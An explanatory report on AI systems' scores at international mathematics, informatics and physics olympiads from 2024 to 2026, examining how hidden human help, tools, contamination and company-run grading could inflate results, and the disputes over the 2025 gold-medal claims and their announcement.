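# AI at international olympiads: genuine reasoning or concealed aid, and how to tell

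## What is a mathematical olympiad, and what would count as concealed aid to an AI?

A mathematical olympiad is a contest in which school students solve a small number of hard problems and write out full proofs. The best known is the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which began in Romania in 1959 with seven countries and now draws teams of up to six students from more than a hundred. Since 2024, AI companies have given the same problems to their systems and reported scores that would have earned a student a medal. The first perfect scores came in July 2026. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports 42 points out of 42 for a model from a Chinese social media company.

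Such scores could mean that machines can now reason through difficult mathematics, or that a person, a leaked solution or a hidden tool did part of the work. To tell which, it helps to know what controls apply when students sit the exam, because several of them are missing when the entrant is a program on a company's own servers.

### The exam and how it is marked

Under the IMO's *General Regulations* (2025), contestants sit two papers on consecutive days, each with three problems and lasting four and a half hours. They work alone, with pens, rulers and compasses, and may not bring books, notes, calculators or any device that can communicate into the room. Smith wrote in *IMO 2016 UK Team Leader’s report* that, by the standard of ordinary school mathematics, the three problems on a paper would rate as "very hard indeed, completely impossible and surely you are joking".

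The problems are secret until the students open the papers, though many adults know them by then. Countries propose new problems, a committee in the host country cuts the proposals down to a shortlist, and the team leaders, who form the Jury, choose six. In 2026 the leaders received the shortlist on 10 July, five days before the first paper. From their arrival until the end of the second paper, leaders may not contact their students, and a leader who recognises a shortlisted problem must tell the Jury.

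The IMO calls its markers coordinators. Evan Chen, who blogs as vEnhance, was a coordinator in 2024 and 2025 and describes the work in *IMO 2024 and 2025* (2025). In 2024 he marked a problem about a snail called Turbo, who must cross a grid of 2024 rows and 2023 columns from top to bottom. Every row except the first and last hides one monster, and no two monsters share a column. Meeting a monster sends Turbo back to the top, but he remembers where it was. Contestants had to find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees he gets across.

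The answer is three, but according to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, a correct answer without a proof earns at most one of the seven points. The student also has to give a strategy that always works within three attempts and prove that no strategy can guarantee success in two. Turbo uses his first attempt to find the monster in the second row. If it is not at the edge of the grid, he can go round it on the left or the right and then straight down its column, which holds no other monster. At most one of these two routes is blocked, because the third row has only one monster. If the monster is at the edge, he needs a cleverer route.

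Before any student had seen this problem, the coordinators solved it and spent most of a day drafting a marking scheme. For nearly all scripts, only two of the scheme's partial-credit items mattered, each worth one point, and most students scored 0, 1 or 7. Coordinators and team leaders read the scripts separately, then meet to agree on a whole number of points. If they cannot agree, the dispute goes to the captain for that problem, then the chief coordinator and finally the Jury. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* explains that coordinators also consult one another to keep their marks consistent.

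Medals depend on rank. The Jury may award them to at most half the contestants unless two thirds of its members vote for more, and gold, silver and bronze should be roughly in the ratio 1:2:3, which gives gold to about one contestant in twelve. Because many students tie, the medal counts rarely match these proportions exactly. *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (Myers, 2026) reports that in 2026 the Jury could award either 20 medals fewer than half the number of contestants or 16 more. It chose the larger number and awarded 55 gold, 105 silver and 189 bronze. An AI system is not a contestant and receives no medal, so "gold-medal level" means only that its score reached that year's gold cutoff for students, which changes from year to year.

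Coordinators judge the student's script. They don't need to ask who wrote it, because invigilators watched the student write it, and they have little need to ask whether the student was reciting a known solution, because the Jury picked problems that were meant to be new. Coordinators can mark a company's file just as strictly, but someone has to find another way to check whether the AI produced the solutions itself and whether it had already seen the problems.

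### What sort of program sits the exam

Most of the recent entrants are language models, programs that learn from a huge amount of text to predict what comes next and write by repeating this prediction. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out a long stretch of working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. Developers usually do this training by reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that turn out well. "Reasoning model" and "reasoning trace" are industry terms, and whether the model actually reasons is a separate question.

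Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while it works on a problem, as opposed to during its training. Longer working uses more of it, and olympiad problems need a lot. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*, gave the 2025 problems to a Google model that could write at most 32,768 tokens of working in one run (a token is a word or a piece of one). The model almost always used all of them on its first draft, and the limit was too low for a typical IMO problem.

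So they built a scaffold, meaning prompts and software around the model that make it try, check and revise. The model drafts a solution and then improves it with a second allowance of tokens. Given a different prompt, the same model checks the solution and lists errors and gaps for the next revision. The scaffold accepts a solution only after it passes the check five times. A simpler way to use computing power is best-of-n, which means generating n attempts and submitting the one that looks best.

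A system can write its proof in ordinary language, as students do, or formally, in a computer language such as Lean. A program called a proof assistant checks every step of a formal proof and rejects the proof if any step lacks a justification. Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, argues for formal proofs in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* because a language model's prose can sound logical without being so.

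Formal checking is excellent evidence that an argument is correct, provided the formal statement matches the original problem, but it doesn't show who wrote the argument. It can also add human work. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that experts had to translate the 2024 olympiad problems into formal languages before Google DeepMind's systems could begin.

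### Help that disclosure cannot repair

Aid can change a score a great deal even when nobody else writes the solutions. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, illustrated this in July 2025 by imagining a team leader who changes the format to help human students. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* reproduces his list. The leader might allow several days per problem, reword the questions, permit internet searches, steer students towards promising approaches, or hand in only the best of six scripts. The leader might also quietly withdraw a team that had produced nothing good. The students would still write every solution, but a team that might miss bronze under normal conditions could reliably reach gold under some of these.

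Such aid is concealed if it affected the result and the people a company wants to convince do not know about it. Disclosure solves the problem for most kinds of aid, but two kinds invalidate an olympiad score even when the company discloses them.

The first is early access to the problems or their solutions. For example, an observer who has seen the shortlist might pass a problem to a friend at an AI company, whose engineers then spend three days adjusting their prompts until the model solves it. The leak would breach the confidentiality the exam depends on, and admitting it later would not make the score comparable with anyone else's. In 2026 companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). That removes the risk of a leak to students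 through the companies, but it does less to protect the AI result, because by then the problems are public and people are writing up solutions.

The second is a person writing or correcting the mathematics. A borderline case comes from First Proof, a test of AI on research problems, set up by a group of mathematicians. OpenAI disclosed in *First Proof submissions* that, for some attempts, it asked its model to expand or clarify parts of a proof after experts had commented on it. The stated aim was to make the reasoning easier to verify, and that may have been the only effect. But asking the model to clarify a particular step also shows it where the proof may be weak.

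Scientific American reported that First Proof's rules forbid human mathematical input. One of the organisers, Lauren Williams of Harvard, asked how anyone could divide the credit once people were involved. There is nothing wrong with joint work by people and machines, but it cannot measure what the machine can do alone, because nobody knows how to subtract the human share.

### Help that is improper only when hidden

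A person choosing among drafts is a milder intervention. OpenAI also disclosed that for some First Proof problems it presented the best of a few attempts, "selected by human judgment". The person writes none of the proof, but telling a correct proof from a plausible wrong one is a large part of doing mathematics, and here a human did it. If the model picks its own best attempt, the choice is part of the system being tested, and the developer should disclose the number of attempts. Riehl compares this to several students who work separately and then submit only their strongest solution.

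Hints in the prompt are the next kind of aid. For the first problem of 2025, Huang and Yang suggested that the model try induction, the standard way to prove a statement for every whole number in turn. For the second, a geometry problem, they suggested coordinates. Their paper disclosed both hints and argued that such general advice mainly saves computing power, since any thorough search would try these methods anyway. This was a guess, but because the hints were public, readers could see that it needed testing without them. Huang and Yang later removed the hints, changing nothing else, and the model still solved both problems but used more computing power. By contrast, a hint as specific as telling the model to send Turbo round the first monster would give away half of the solution, which amounts to a person writing the mathematics.

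Web search and other tools can be harmless or can invalidate a result, depending on how they are used. An engineer can legitimately let a model run code to test small cases of a problem, which students may not do, as long as nobody describes the result as achieved under exam conditions. But if a search finds the solution to the exam problem itself, the result no longer measures the model's reasoning, even if the company discloses the search. Huang and Yang left out some stronger models because the available interfaces gave them no way to turn off web search.

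Training aimed at the contest is the least suspicious kind of aid, since human contestants also train for years. Google DeepMind said that it gave its 2025 system extra training on problem-solving and theorem-proving data, a curated set of good solutions to other problems, and general tips on IMO problems. This isn't cheating, but it affects what a reader may infer about the model's ability outside olympiads, so it belongs in the report of the result. DeepMind researcher Vinay Ramasesh later said that a version without the IMO-specific material reached the same score, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's Gemini wins Mathematical Olympiad gold using only natural language*.

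Memorised solutions fit this scheme badly because memorisation may happen without anyone being dishonest or even knowing about it. Suppose a developer trains a model on a large part of the web, including a forum page with a solution to an old olympiad problem, and someone later tests the model on that problem. This is called contamination: the test problem, its solution or a close variant was in the training data or otherwise available to the model. The published score is misleading even if the developer does not know about the contamination, but it involves concealed aid only if the developer knows and does not disclose it.

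All of this assumes that the contest has no rule about tools or human selection. If the organisers forbid them, using them breaks the rules whether or not the company discloses it.

### Who produced the solution, and what kind of ability it shows

If an entry's records are complete and show that no person intervened, the web was off, and the model made one attempt with no hint, they establish the solution's provenance, meaning who or what produced it. We still would not know how the model produced it. A current model given the snail problem may recite one of the solutions that have been online since 2024. Its answer would deserve seven points under the marking scheme, and the model would have had no help from anyone during the test.

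Changing the problem is one way to find out. If a row could hold two monsters, both ways round the first might be blocked, and the old argument would no longer work. A system that had worked out the argument should detect this, while one that had memorized it might well repeat the old proof.

A model can also receive outside help and still have to do much of the reasoning itself. Huang and Yang suggested induction to their model, so its solution was not entirely its own. But the problem asked which numbers of lines of a certain type are possible in a certain arrangement, and the model still had to find those numbers and work out how to reduce a large case to a smaller one.

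Whether to call this reasoning depends partly on what the word means. Riehl stresses that a language model is at its core predicting text, and some people will want understanding, or even experience, before they call anything reasoning. Olympiad results cannot settle that dispute, but we can test for reasoning in a more modest sense. In this sense, a system reasons about a problem if it works out steps it had not already stored for that problem, and if those steps change in the right way when the problem does.

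The two questions also need different evidence. Establishing where a solution came from requires records of the run or, better, outsiders who control it. Harvard FAS describes one First Proof experiment in which the organisers entered every query themselves instead of relying on runs inside the companies. Assessing the kind of ability requires testing the system on new and altered problems and reading its solutions closely. The coordinators certify only that a proof is correct, so their mark is not direct evidence on either question. Luong and Lockhart of Google DeepMind acknowledged in 2025 that the IMO's review of the company's answers did not extend to validating the system or the process behind them.

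## What have AI systems scored at olympiads from 2024 to 2026?

In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42 on the IMO problems and took up to three days on some of them. In 2026 two Chinese companies reported scores of 42. The conditions also changed. An IMO mark covers only the proof, so most of what we know about how a system produced it comes from the developer. The table gives the stated conditions for the main entries, with the lowest student score that earned gold in brackets. A dash means the accounts cited below give no detail.

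| Contest and system | Score (gold cutoff) | Time | Form of the problems | Tools and aids | Who graded | Could the public use the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2024: AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (Google DeepMind) | 28/42 (29) | Minutes for one problem, up to three days for others | Formal translations by experts | Lean, geometry software | Software checked the steps; official IMO grading of AI began in 2025 | No |
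| IMO 2025: experimental model (OpenAI) | 35/42 (35) | Two 4.5-hour sessions | Official text | No tools, no internet | Three former IMO medallists | No |
| IMO 2025: Gemini Deep Think (Google DeepMind) | 35/42 (35) | Within the 4.5-hour limit | Official text | Solutions to other problems, general tips | IMO coordinators | Not at the time |
| IMO 2026: dots-note-3.0 (Xiaohongshu) | 42/42 (29) | Deadline set in advance, length — | Ordinary language | — | IMO | A model of the same series, from August 2026 |
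| IMO 2026: Celia (Huawei) | 42/42 (29) | Deadline set in advance, length — | — | — | IMO | — |
| IMO 2026: Nemotron 3 Ultra system (NVIDIA) | 30/42 (29) | Two 4.5-hour sessions | Official text | No tools, no internet | IMO | Yes |
| Informatics olympiad 2026: Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC (NVIDIA) | 535.4/600 (361.12) | Two five-hour sessions | Official tasks | Running code locally, no internet | The contest's submission platform, unofficially | Release planned |

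### From formal translations to ordinary language

AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 IMO. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) puts that score one point below the gold cutoff. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean. AlphaGeometry 2 belongs to a line of systems in which a language model guides a symbolic engine, a program that derives geometric facts by fixed rules.

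However, the comparison with a student silver medallist is loose, because the systems worked under different conditions. In a passage quoted on Simon Willison's blog, Google said that its systems needed only minutes for one problem but up to three days for others. Students get nine hours for all six. According to Luong and Lockhart, experts translated the problems for the systems and then translated the finished proofs back. Google disclosed both the extra time and the translation, so neither was concealed aid.

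On 19 July 2025, Alexander Wei, a researcher at OpenAI, announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that OpenAI had not entered the competition and ran the problems itself. According to Wei's announcement, which Willison also quotes, the model read the official statements without translation and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, in two 4.5-hour sessions, without tools or internet access. Wei credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more test-time compute, and said the company had not used a narrow method built for the task.

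Three former IMO medallists marked each of OpenAI's solutions independently. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) points out that the IMO did not grade them.

Google announced the same score two days later, also for five complete solutions. Its entry was an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, which explores several possible solutions at once and combines them before answering. IMO coordinators marked the proofs by the criteria they used for students. Nobody outside the company could use this version at the time. Luong and Lockhart said a group of testers, including mathematicians, would get a version of it before paying subscribers.

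The two scores of 35 therefore rest on different evidence. The IMO vouches for Google's marks, while OpenAI's come from graders who were not acting for the IMO. Readers had only each company's word for the conditions of its run, such as the time limit and the absence of human help.

Two other companies worked in Lean that year. Harmonic, an American start-up, produced machine-checked proofs of five problems. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, earned 30 points, a silver-level score for a student, with a system that had about three days. The Lean check leaves little doubt about the proofs, but ByteDance's system, like Google's in 2024, had far more time than a student gets, which weakens the comparison with human scores.

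### Problem 6 of 2025

Both 35-point systems failed on the sixth problem, and a likely reason is the nature of the problem itself. The task is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 × 2025 grid, without overlaps, so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square.

The natural first try is to leave a diagonal uncovered. The first and last rows then need one tile each, and every other row needs two, one on each side of its gap, for a total of 4,048 tiles. This is the minimum for gaps on the diagonal, because no rectangle can cover two of the squares directly to the right of a gap without also covering a gap, and the same holds for the squares directly to the left. A solver who proves this may wrongly conclude that 4,048 is the answer to the whole problem.

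Some other arrangements of the gaps need fewer tiles than the diagonal. On a four-by-four grid, the diagonal needs six tiles, but five are enough if the gaps in rows one to four are in columns two, four, one and three respectively. One two-by-two tile then covers the middle of the grid, and four tiles of two squares each surround it in a pinwheel. Because 2025 is 45 times 45, a larger version of this pattern fits the olympiad's grid and needs only 2,112 tiles, which is the correct answer. The solver must also prove that no other arrangement of gaps does better.

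This explanation is an inference from the mathematics. There may also be no need to look for a weakness peculiar to machines, because most of the students failed to solve the problem too. According to figures that Willison gives, only six of the 630 contestants got full marks on it, 55 got partial marks, and the rest, about nine in ten, got zero.

### The 2026 scores

The students sat the 2026 papers in Shanghai on 15 and 16 July, according to the Australian Maths Trust's *Australia’s brightest young mathematicians compete on the world stage in Shanghai* (2026). The following week, Xiaohongshu (RedNote) and Huawei each announced a perfect score, according to an Agence France-Presse report that GMA News published as *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*.

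Xiaohongshu disclosed more, saying that it had submitted its solutions to the organisers for grading and that "any form of human intervention was strictly prohibited" during the test. That statement does not explain how the rule was enforced. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 adds in *小红书大模型IMO满分夺金 创新解法惊艳全场* (2026) that dots-note-3.0 worked in ordinary language from reading the problem to writing the proof.

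At the time of the announcement, dots-note-3.0 was still in beta. Chen, in the South China Morning Post, described it as the lightest model in the dots3 family. On 14 August the company released dots3-note preview, whose trained parameters anyone can download. It has 280 billion parameters and uses 16 billion of them at a time, according to 字母榜's *全球首个IMO满分AI，正在研究怎么帮你搞装修、办婚礼* (2026). That article describes it as part of the same series as the olympiad model, so testing the released model may not be testing the one that scored 42.

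There is much less information about Celia, Huawei's system. The company said that Celia had shown "comprehensive problem-solving capabilities" across several fields of mathematics, a description that doesn't include the number of attempts, the tools or the computing power.

The chipmaker NVIDIA scored lower but published by far the fullest account of a 2026 entry. It entered officially and got 30 points, one above the gold cutoff. Moshkov and colleagues, who built the system, report full marks on four problems and one point each on problems 3 and 6. The system received the organisers' text and worked for two 4.5-hour sessions without internet access, a proof assistant or any other outside tools. NVIDIA has since released the models, training data, code and submitted proofs.

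It also published how much computing the run used. For each problem, three versions of the same model wrote 384 proofs in the first round. Two of the versions then judged every proof eight times each, and the system accepted a proof only if all sixteen judgments gave it full marks. If none passed, the models revised the best ones and tried again. The whole competition took about 4,800 GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one of the specialised chips that run such models.

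The system finished each of its six submitted proofs within 100 minutes of the start of that problem's session and did not improve them in the remaining time. When the team let the search on problem 6 continue past the deadline, the system found a better solution after 8 hours and 25 minutes. Independent mathematicians, who had not seen the official marking scheme, gave it four points out of seven. That mark would have raised the total by three points to 33, so the time limit may have lowered the system's score.

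NVIDIA's run is a rare case in which a system's own marking can be compared with official grades. During the contest, the system's judges put its total at roughly 32 points, and a jury of three models from other companies later gave about the same total. Both gave credit on problems 3 and 6 that the official graders refused. The two-point error is small, but with the gold cutoff at 29, an error of that size could lead to a silver-level score being announced as gold.

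Other 2026 results were not officially marked. AxiomProver, a system from the start-up Axiom Math, solved all six problems with proofs that Lean accepted. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) describes an open-source system, HOA, that also solved all six, using Axiom's formal versions of the problems. The paper's scoring was all or nothing, which is stricter than the IMO's, since a coordinator can give six points for a proof with a small gap. But HOA didn't have to interpret the original wording, because it started from the formal versions.

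Agence France-Presse described Huawei and Xiaohongshu as the first to announce 2026 scores, so Google and OpenAI, the leaders of 2025, had not published any by then. It is unclear whether they had entered. Their models may well have been capable of high scores, because Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, said that he had given the problems to four systems himself, including one from OpenAI, and that all four scored 42.

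### Where the scores would have placed a student

Scores from different years are not directly comparable, because medals depend on rank and the gold cutoff drops when a paper is harder. The cutoff was 29 points in 2024, 35 in 2025 and 29 again in 2026. NVIDIA's 30 in 2026 was therefore one point above the cutoff, while the 35 that OpenAI and Google each scored in 2025 exactly met it.

At the 2025 International Math Olympiad, the AI systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35. This was the most common score in the contest, so they tied with dozens of teenagers. Twenty-six students scored higher, according to TBPN Digest's *Human teenagers outscored Google DeepMind and OpenAI at the International Math Olympiad* (2025), and five of them had full marks. About a tenth of the students won gold. Silver began at 28 and bronze at 19, according to BestHub's *100k‑Token Natural‑Language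 Reasoning Enables a 30B‑A3B Model to Reach Olympiad Gold Level*.

The 2026 IMO was harder for students. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* (2026), a blog post from a company that makes a coding tool, gives the median student score as 16. The median was zero on problems 3 and 6, the only problems on which NVIDIA's system lost points. Seven of the 666 contestants scored 42, as did at least two AI systems. In 2025, five of 630 students reached that score, and no AI system was known to have done so.

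Celia and dots-note-3.0 both got perfect scores, matching the seven best students. The IMO results therefore can't show whether either system would have beaten those students on a harder paper, or which of the two systems is better.

### Informatics

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a contest in which school students write programs for six tasks, worth 100 points each, over two days. The contest's servers run every submitted program on hidden tests and award points for each group of tests it passes, so nobody has to judge a written argument. The rules let contestants submit up to 50 programs per task and see their scores along the way, though repeated attempts like these would change the nature of an IMO result.

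*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI systems reached gold level at the IOI before 2026. OpenAI first built a specialised system for the 2024 contest around a procedure its engineers designed by hand. Its later model o3 passed the 2024 gold threshold within the official submission limit. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported a gold-level result on the 2025 tasks.

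Ficek and colleagues, who also work at NVIDIA, tested their own models on the 2025 tasks after the contest. Their larger model averaged about 304 points with a single program per task, below the gold line of 438.3. With 50 submissions per task and feedback on their scores, it averaged 502. It wrote up to 200 programs per task, submitted ten that differed from one another, and used their scores to write the next batch, for five rounds. Students get the same feedback and number of submissions, but they cannot write 200 programs before choosing ten.

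The team then used the 2025 tasks to tune a version for 2026 and ran it during the 2026 contest, before the tasks became public. It scored 535.4 out of 600, above the gold line of 361.12 and the best student's 498.27. Ficek and colleagues believe that no AI system had outscored the top student on an IOI problem set before. The system kept to the students' time limits, had no internet access and could run code locally, as the rules allow. It used up to 760 high-end chips. The IOI did not supervise the run or include it in the rankings, so the score is unofficial and, again, only the developer has vouched for the conditions.

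Because one live run could have been lucky, the team ran its standard procedure on the 2026 tasks five more times after the contest, scoring between 495.0 and 545.8. Every run was far above the gold line, but the weakest would have finished just behind the best student. The runs are therefore much stronger evidence of gold-level performance than of outperforming every human contestant. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* later reported 600 out of 600 for HOA on the same tasks.

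### Physics and chemistry

Students at the International Physics Olympiad sit a theory exam worth 30 points and an experimental exam worth 20; the AI results here are for the theory exam. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (Huang, 2026) describes a simple agent built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. An agent is a program that lets a model work through a task in several steps. This one got full marks on the 2025 theory problems in all five runs. Earlier AI systems had reached gold level on the same problems but scored below the best student.

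Huang warns that the 2025 problems or their solutions may have been in this model's training data, because Google released it after the contest. There was less time for the 2026 problems to enter training data, and HOA scored 30 out of 30 on them. HOA also reached the gold threshold at the 2026 chemistry olympiad. Even a perfect score on the physics theory exam doesn't measure performance on the experimental exam, in which students have to set up apparatus and take measurements themselves.

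## Who checked the 2025 gold-medal claims, and what did they check?

In 2025 the IMO confirmed Google DeepMind's score of 35 points, while graders hired by OpenAI gave its model the same score. As far as the public record shows, no outsider observed either system while it worked on the problems.

### Warnings before the contest

In late June 2025, users of a public forum for the proof language Lean were guessing how AI systems would do at that year's olympiad, in Jiang's thread *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025* (2025). Joseph Myers, who went on to attend the olympiad in Australia, proposed in the thread how to mark the AI attempts. He said the coordinators who had marked the students on a problem should also mark the AI attempts at it. A system that tried a problem many times should choose for itself which attempts to hand in and keep them to roughly the length of a student's script. Because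 the marking schemes are confidential, he added, a company that wanted a comparable mark should already have been talking to the organisers for some time.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, worried that a company could choose how the questions were posed and then mark its own answers. A team working in Lean chooses how to translate each question into code, and it can privately try several translations until the machine makes progress on one. A team working in ordinary language can mark its own answers and present the best of a hundred attempts. In both cases, outsiders don't see the process, although, as Buzzard said, science is supposed to be reproducible. He also pointed out that nobody would know which companies had tried the problems and kept quiet about a poor result. He had written to the organisers to suggest an official Lean translation, and they had not replied.

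OpenAI's and Google's systems both worked from the official questions, but OpenAI arranged its own marking, and both companies ran their systems in private.

### What the IMO arranged with the companies

Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025) notes that AI systems could not officially compete in the IMO, and *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* reports that there were no formal agreements or rules about their participation. Axios reported that only Google "officially entered the competition", but this can only mean that Google cooperated with the organisers, not that it sat the exam under the regulations that bind students.

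Google and OpenAI describe the IMO's approach to them differently. Thang Luong, who led Google's effort, told TechCrunch that Google had worked with the organisers since the previous year (*OpenAI and Google outdo the mathletes but not each other*, republished by BusinessGhana). In the same article, Noam Brown of OpenAI said his company had not known about an informal test with Google. According to Brown, the IMO had emailed OpenAI about two months before the results to propose a contest in Lean. He said OpenAI declined because it was working on reasoning in ordinary language, and that nobody offered it an alternative.

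Both accounts may be true, in which case Google had an opportunity that OpenAI did not know about. But *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* quotes a person involved in the arrangements who was confident that OpenAI could have joined if it had asked the IMO. The quotation comes from an anonymous source via Mikhail Samin, who publicly criticised OpenAI's conduct. Still, OpenAI knew that the IMO was interested in AI entries and could easily have emailed to ask about independent marking.

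According to Samin, the companies that did cooperate met IMO representatives in person on 16 July and agreed to announce nothing before 28 July. The olympiad's closing-day statement, which a user posted in Jiang's thread, adds that the IMO had invited some AI companies to a fringe event, where they presented their work to students, and that these companies had "privately tested" their models on the problems. The statement does not list the companies or describe the test conditions, so a reader cannot tell how many systems tried the problems or how many did badly.

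### OpenAI's announcement and the embargo

OpenAI published its result on Saturday 19 July, at about 6 p.m. Queensland time. One of that year's graders, an Australian volunteer, complained in the blog post *IMO 2025* (2025) that an AI company had made its announcement within an hour of the students receiving their medals. The post does not name the company, but the timing fits OpenAI. The grader thought the students deserved to have the attention to themselves for much longer.

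Brown replied to such criticism that OpenAI had spoken to an IMO board member beforehand. The board member asked it to wait until the award ceremony was over, and it did. Brown said nobody had asked for a later date.

*OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* (Edwards, 2025), an Ars Technica article, reported a coordinator's claim that OpenAI had announced its result without waiting for the closing ceremony. This claim is probably a garbled version of something Myers wrote. The article quotes the coordinator as calling OpenAI's conduct "rude and inappropriate", and Myers had used exactly these words on the Lean forum that day, but he complained that the announcement came before the closing *party*. The grader's blog post also puts the announcement after the ceremony, so Brown's account holds up on this point.

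There is no sign that OpenAI ever agreed to wait until 28 July to announce its results, although Edwards also wrote that it appeared to have violated an embargo agreement. The start-up Harmonic confirmed on 20 July that the IMO Board had asked it and the other participating companies to wait until that date, but Brown says that OpenAI never heard of the request. OpenAI did ignore the wish of many people at the olympiad that companies wait longer. Myers talked to the IMO's Secretary General, Ria van Huffel, at the closing party, and she was happy for him to pass on the general feeling of the Jury and the coordinators that it was rude to announce AI results so soon. The coordinators thought companies should wait at least a week after the closing ceremony. Myers added that he could not speak for the Board.

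Google also published before the embargo's original end date of 28 July. A Reuters report on GDN Online quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, saying that his company had held back out of respect for the IMO Board's original request. On 21 July, Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, told Reuters that cooperating companies could now publish, and Google did so the same day. Harmonic waited until 28 July.

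None of this bears directly on whether the scores were genuine, since a company can be discourteous and still honest. But much of the public argument in the first days was about timing, which outsiders could establish from timestamps, unlike how the proofs were produced.

### How far to trust OpenAI's own markers

Alexander Wei, who led the OpenAI project, said in the Sequoia Capital podcast *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that the team had read many of the model's attempts during testing, but that it hired the three former medallists from outside the company to mark the proofs. All three had to agree on each proof. Edwards adds that the marking was blind. Myers did not think that any of the 91 coordinators in Australia had taken part in it.

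Luong, who was speaking for the one large competitor that had official marks, argued that this was not enough. He told TechCrunch that the IMO has its own marking guideline and that an evaluation without it "could not make any claim about gold-medal level". OpenAI answered that its markers understood the grading system.

His objection would be very strong if OpenAI had claimed partial credit, because outsiders can't guess which incomplete ideas the coordinators will reward. Myers had warned in June that the most obvious ideas on problems 3 and 6 may earn nothing. But OpenAI claimed full marks on five problems, and a marker hardly needs the scheme to grade a complete and correct proof. OpenAI claimed nothing on the sixth problem, for which its model produced no solution.

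OpenAI's score of 35 was exactly the gold cutoff, so if a coordinator had taken off a single point, the score would have been silver-level. The marking in 2025 was strict, at least on problem 3, which vEnhance coordinated. He had to call over the problem captain several times to assure a team leader that the scheme really was that harsh. In some of the troublesome scripts, the student had made a small, fixable slip and so got the final constant wrong. Three medallists who had never seen the scheme could have been more forgiving of such slips than the coordinators.

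The style of the proofs made lenient grading more of a worry. Wei himself called it "a little atrocious". One user of the Lean forum could not understand the proofs at all and thought the score would depend on how charitable the grader was. In Asher's thread *OpenAI IMO Gold Medal* (2025), Alex Meiburg reported seeing some people praise the style as efficient and unambiguous and others say they wanted to deduct points for it.

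However, OpenAI put the proofs online, so nobody has to rely on the panel of three medallists. A reader who checked the solutions to problems 1, 4 and 5 found OpenAI's solution to problem 4 long-winded and circular but thought all three would most likely get full marks. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* that if the proofs contained an error worth a point, someone would have spotted it by then. He was writing only days after the announcement, but many capable people had a motive to look. The score of 35 is therefore probably right, and the publication of the proofs is a better reason to believe it than the panel's grading.

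### Dolinar's two statements

Dolinar made two public statements about AI results within three days, and on a quick reading they seem to conflict.

In the first, part of the closing-day statement of 19 July, he said it was exciting to see progress but that the IMO "cannot validate the methods". It could not say how much computing power a company had used, "whether there was any human involvement", or whether anyone could reproduce the results. It could say, he added, that a correct proof is valid whether a student or an AI model produced it.

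The second appeared in Google's announcement of 21 July, where Luong and Lockhart quote him as confirming that Google DeepMind "has reached the much-desired milestone" of 35 points. He called the solutions astonishing in many respects and said the graders found them clear, precise and mostly easy to follow.

The two statements are compatible if the IMO certified only the marks. A coordinator could give an unsigned solution seven points without knowing who wrote it or how many failed drafts were discarded. Google's note that the IMO's review covered only the answers fits this reading.

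Still, the second statement is easy to misread. Crediting Google DeepMind with a milestone assumes that Google's system wrote the proofs, and the IMO had no means of checking that. When the IMO certifies a student's mark, it also vouches that the student wrote the proofs. Readers are used to this, so they will naturally take "certified by the IMO" to cover both the mark and the authorship.

### Coordinators who reject the word "official"

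Some graders of the students' scripts dispute even the narrower claim that Google's marks were official. Google's announcement had described its results as "officially graded and certified by IMO coordinators". The next day the Australian grader wrote in *IMO 2025* that any claim to be "officially graded" was a misrepresentation at best. The grader argued that asking one or two coordinators for their opinion is very different from submitting work through a channel backed by everyone in charge, including the leaders of the problem setting and the coordination.

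The grader also said that at the dinner after the closing ceremony, employees of an AI company brought laptops to graders and asked them to mark their model's solutions on the spot. A different company had just announced its result. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* independently reports the same thing, evidently at the same event, and guesses that the companies wanted to publish quickly.

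This coordinator objects that a verdict given at a party is reached without the confidential scheme or the usual discussion with team leaders and other coordinators. The coordinator also objects that a company can keep quiet about scoring zero on a problem, whereas a student's zero is published. Several people at the olympiad doubted the scientific value of the "official certification" because there were no details of what it involved.

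Neither witness names the company with the laptops, and it may not have been Google, since several companies were testing models that week. Hassabis later said that Google "didn't announce on Friday" out of respect for the Board's request, which suggests that Google already knew its result, or at least expected a good one, the day before the party. If coordinators had marked its proofs by then, they did so somewhere other than the party. But this inference relies heavily on one remark, and a Google employee was also quoted that weekend as saying that the results were still being verified.

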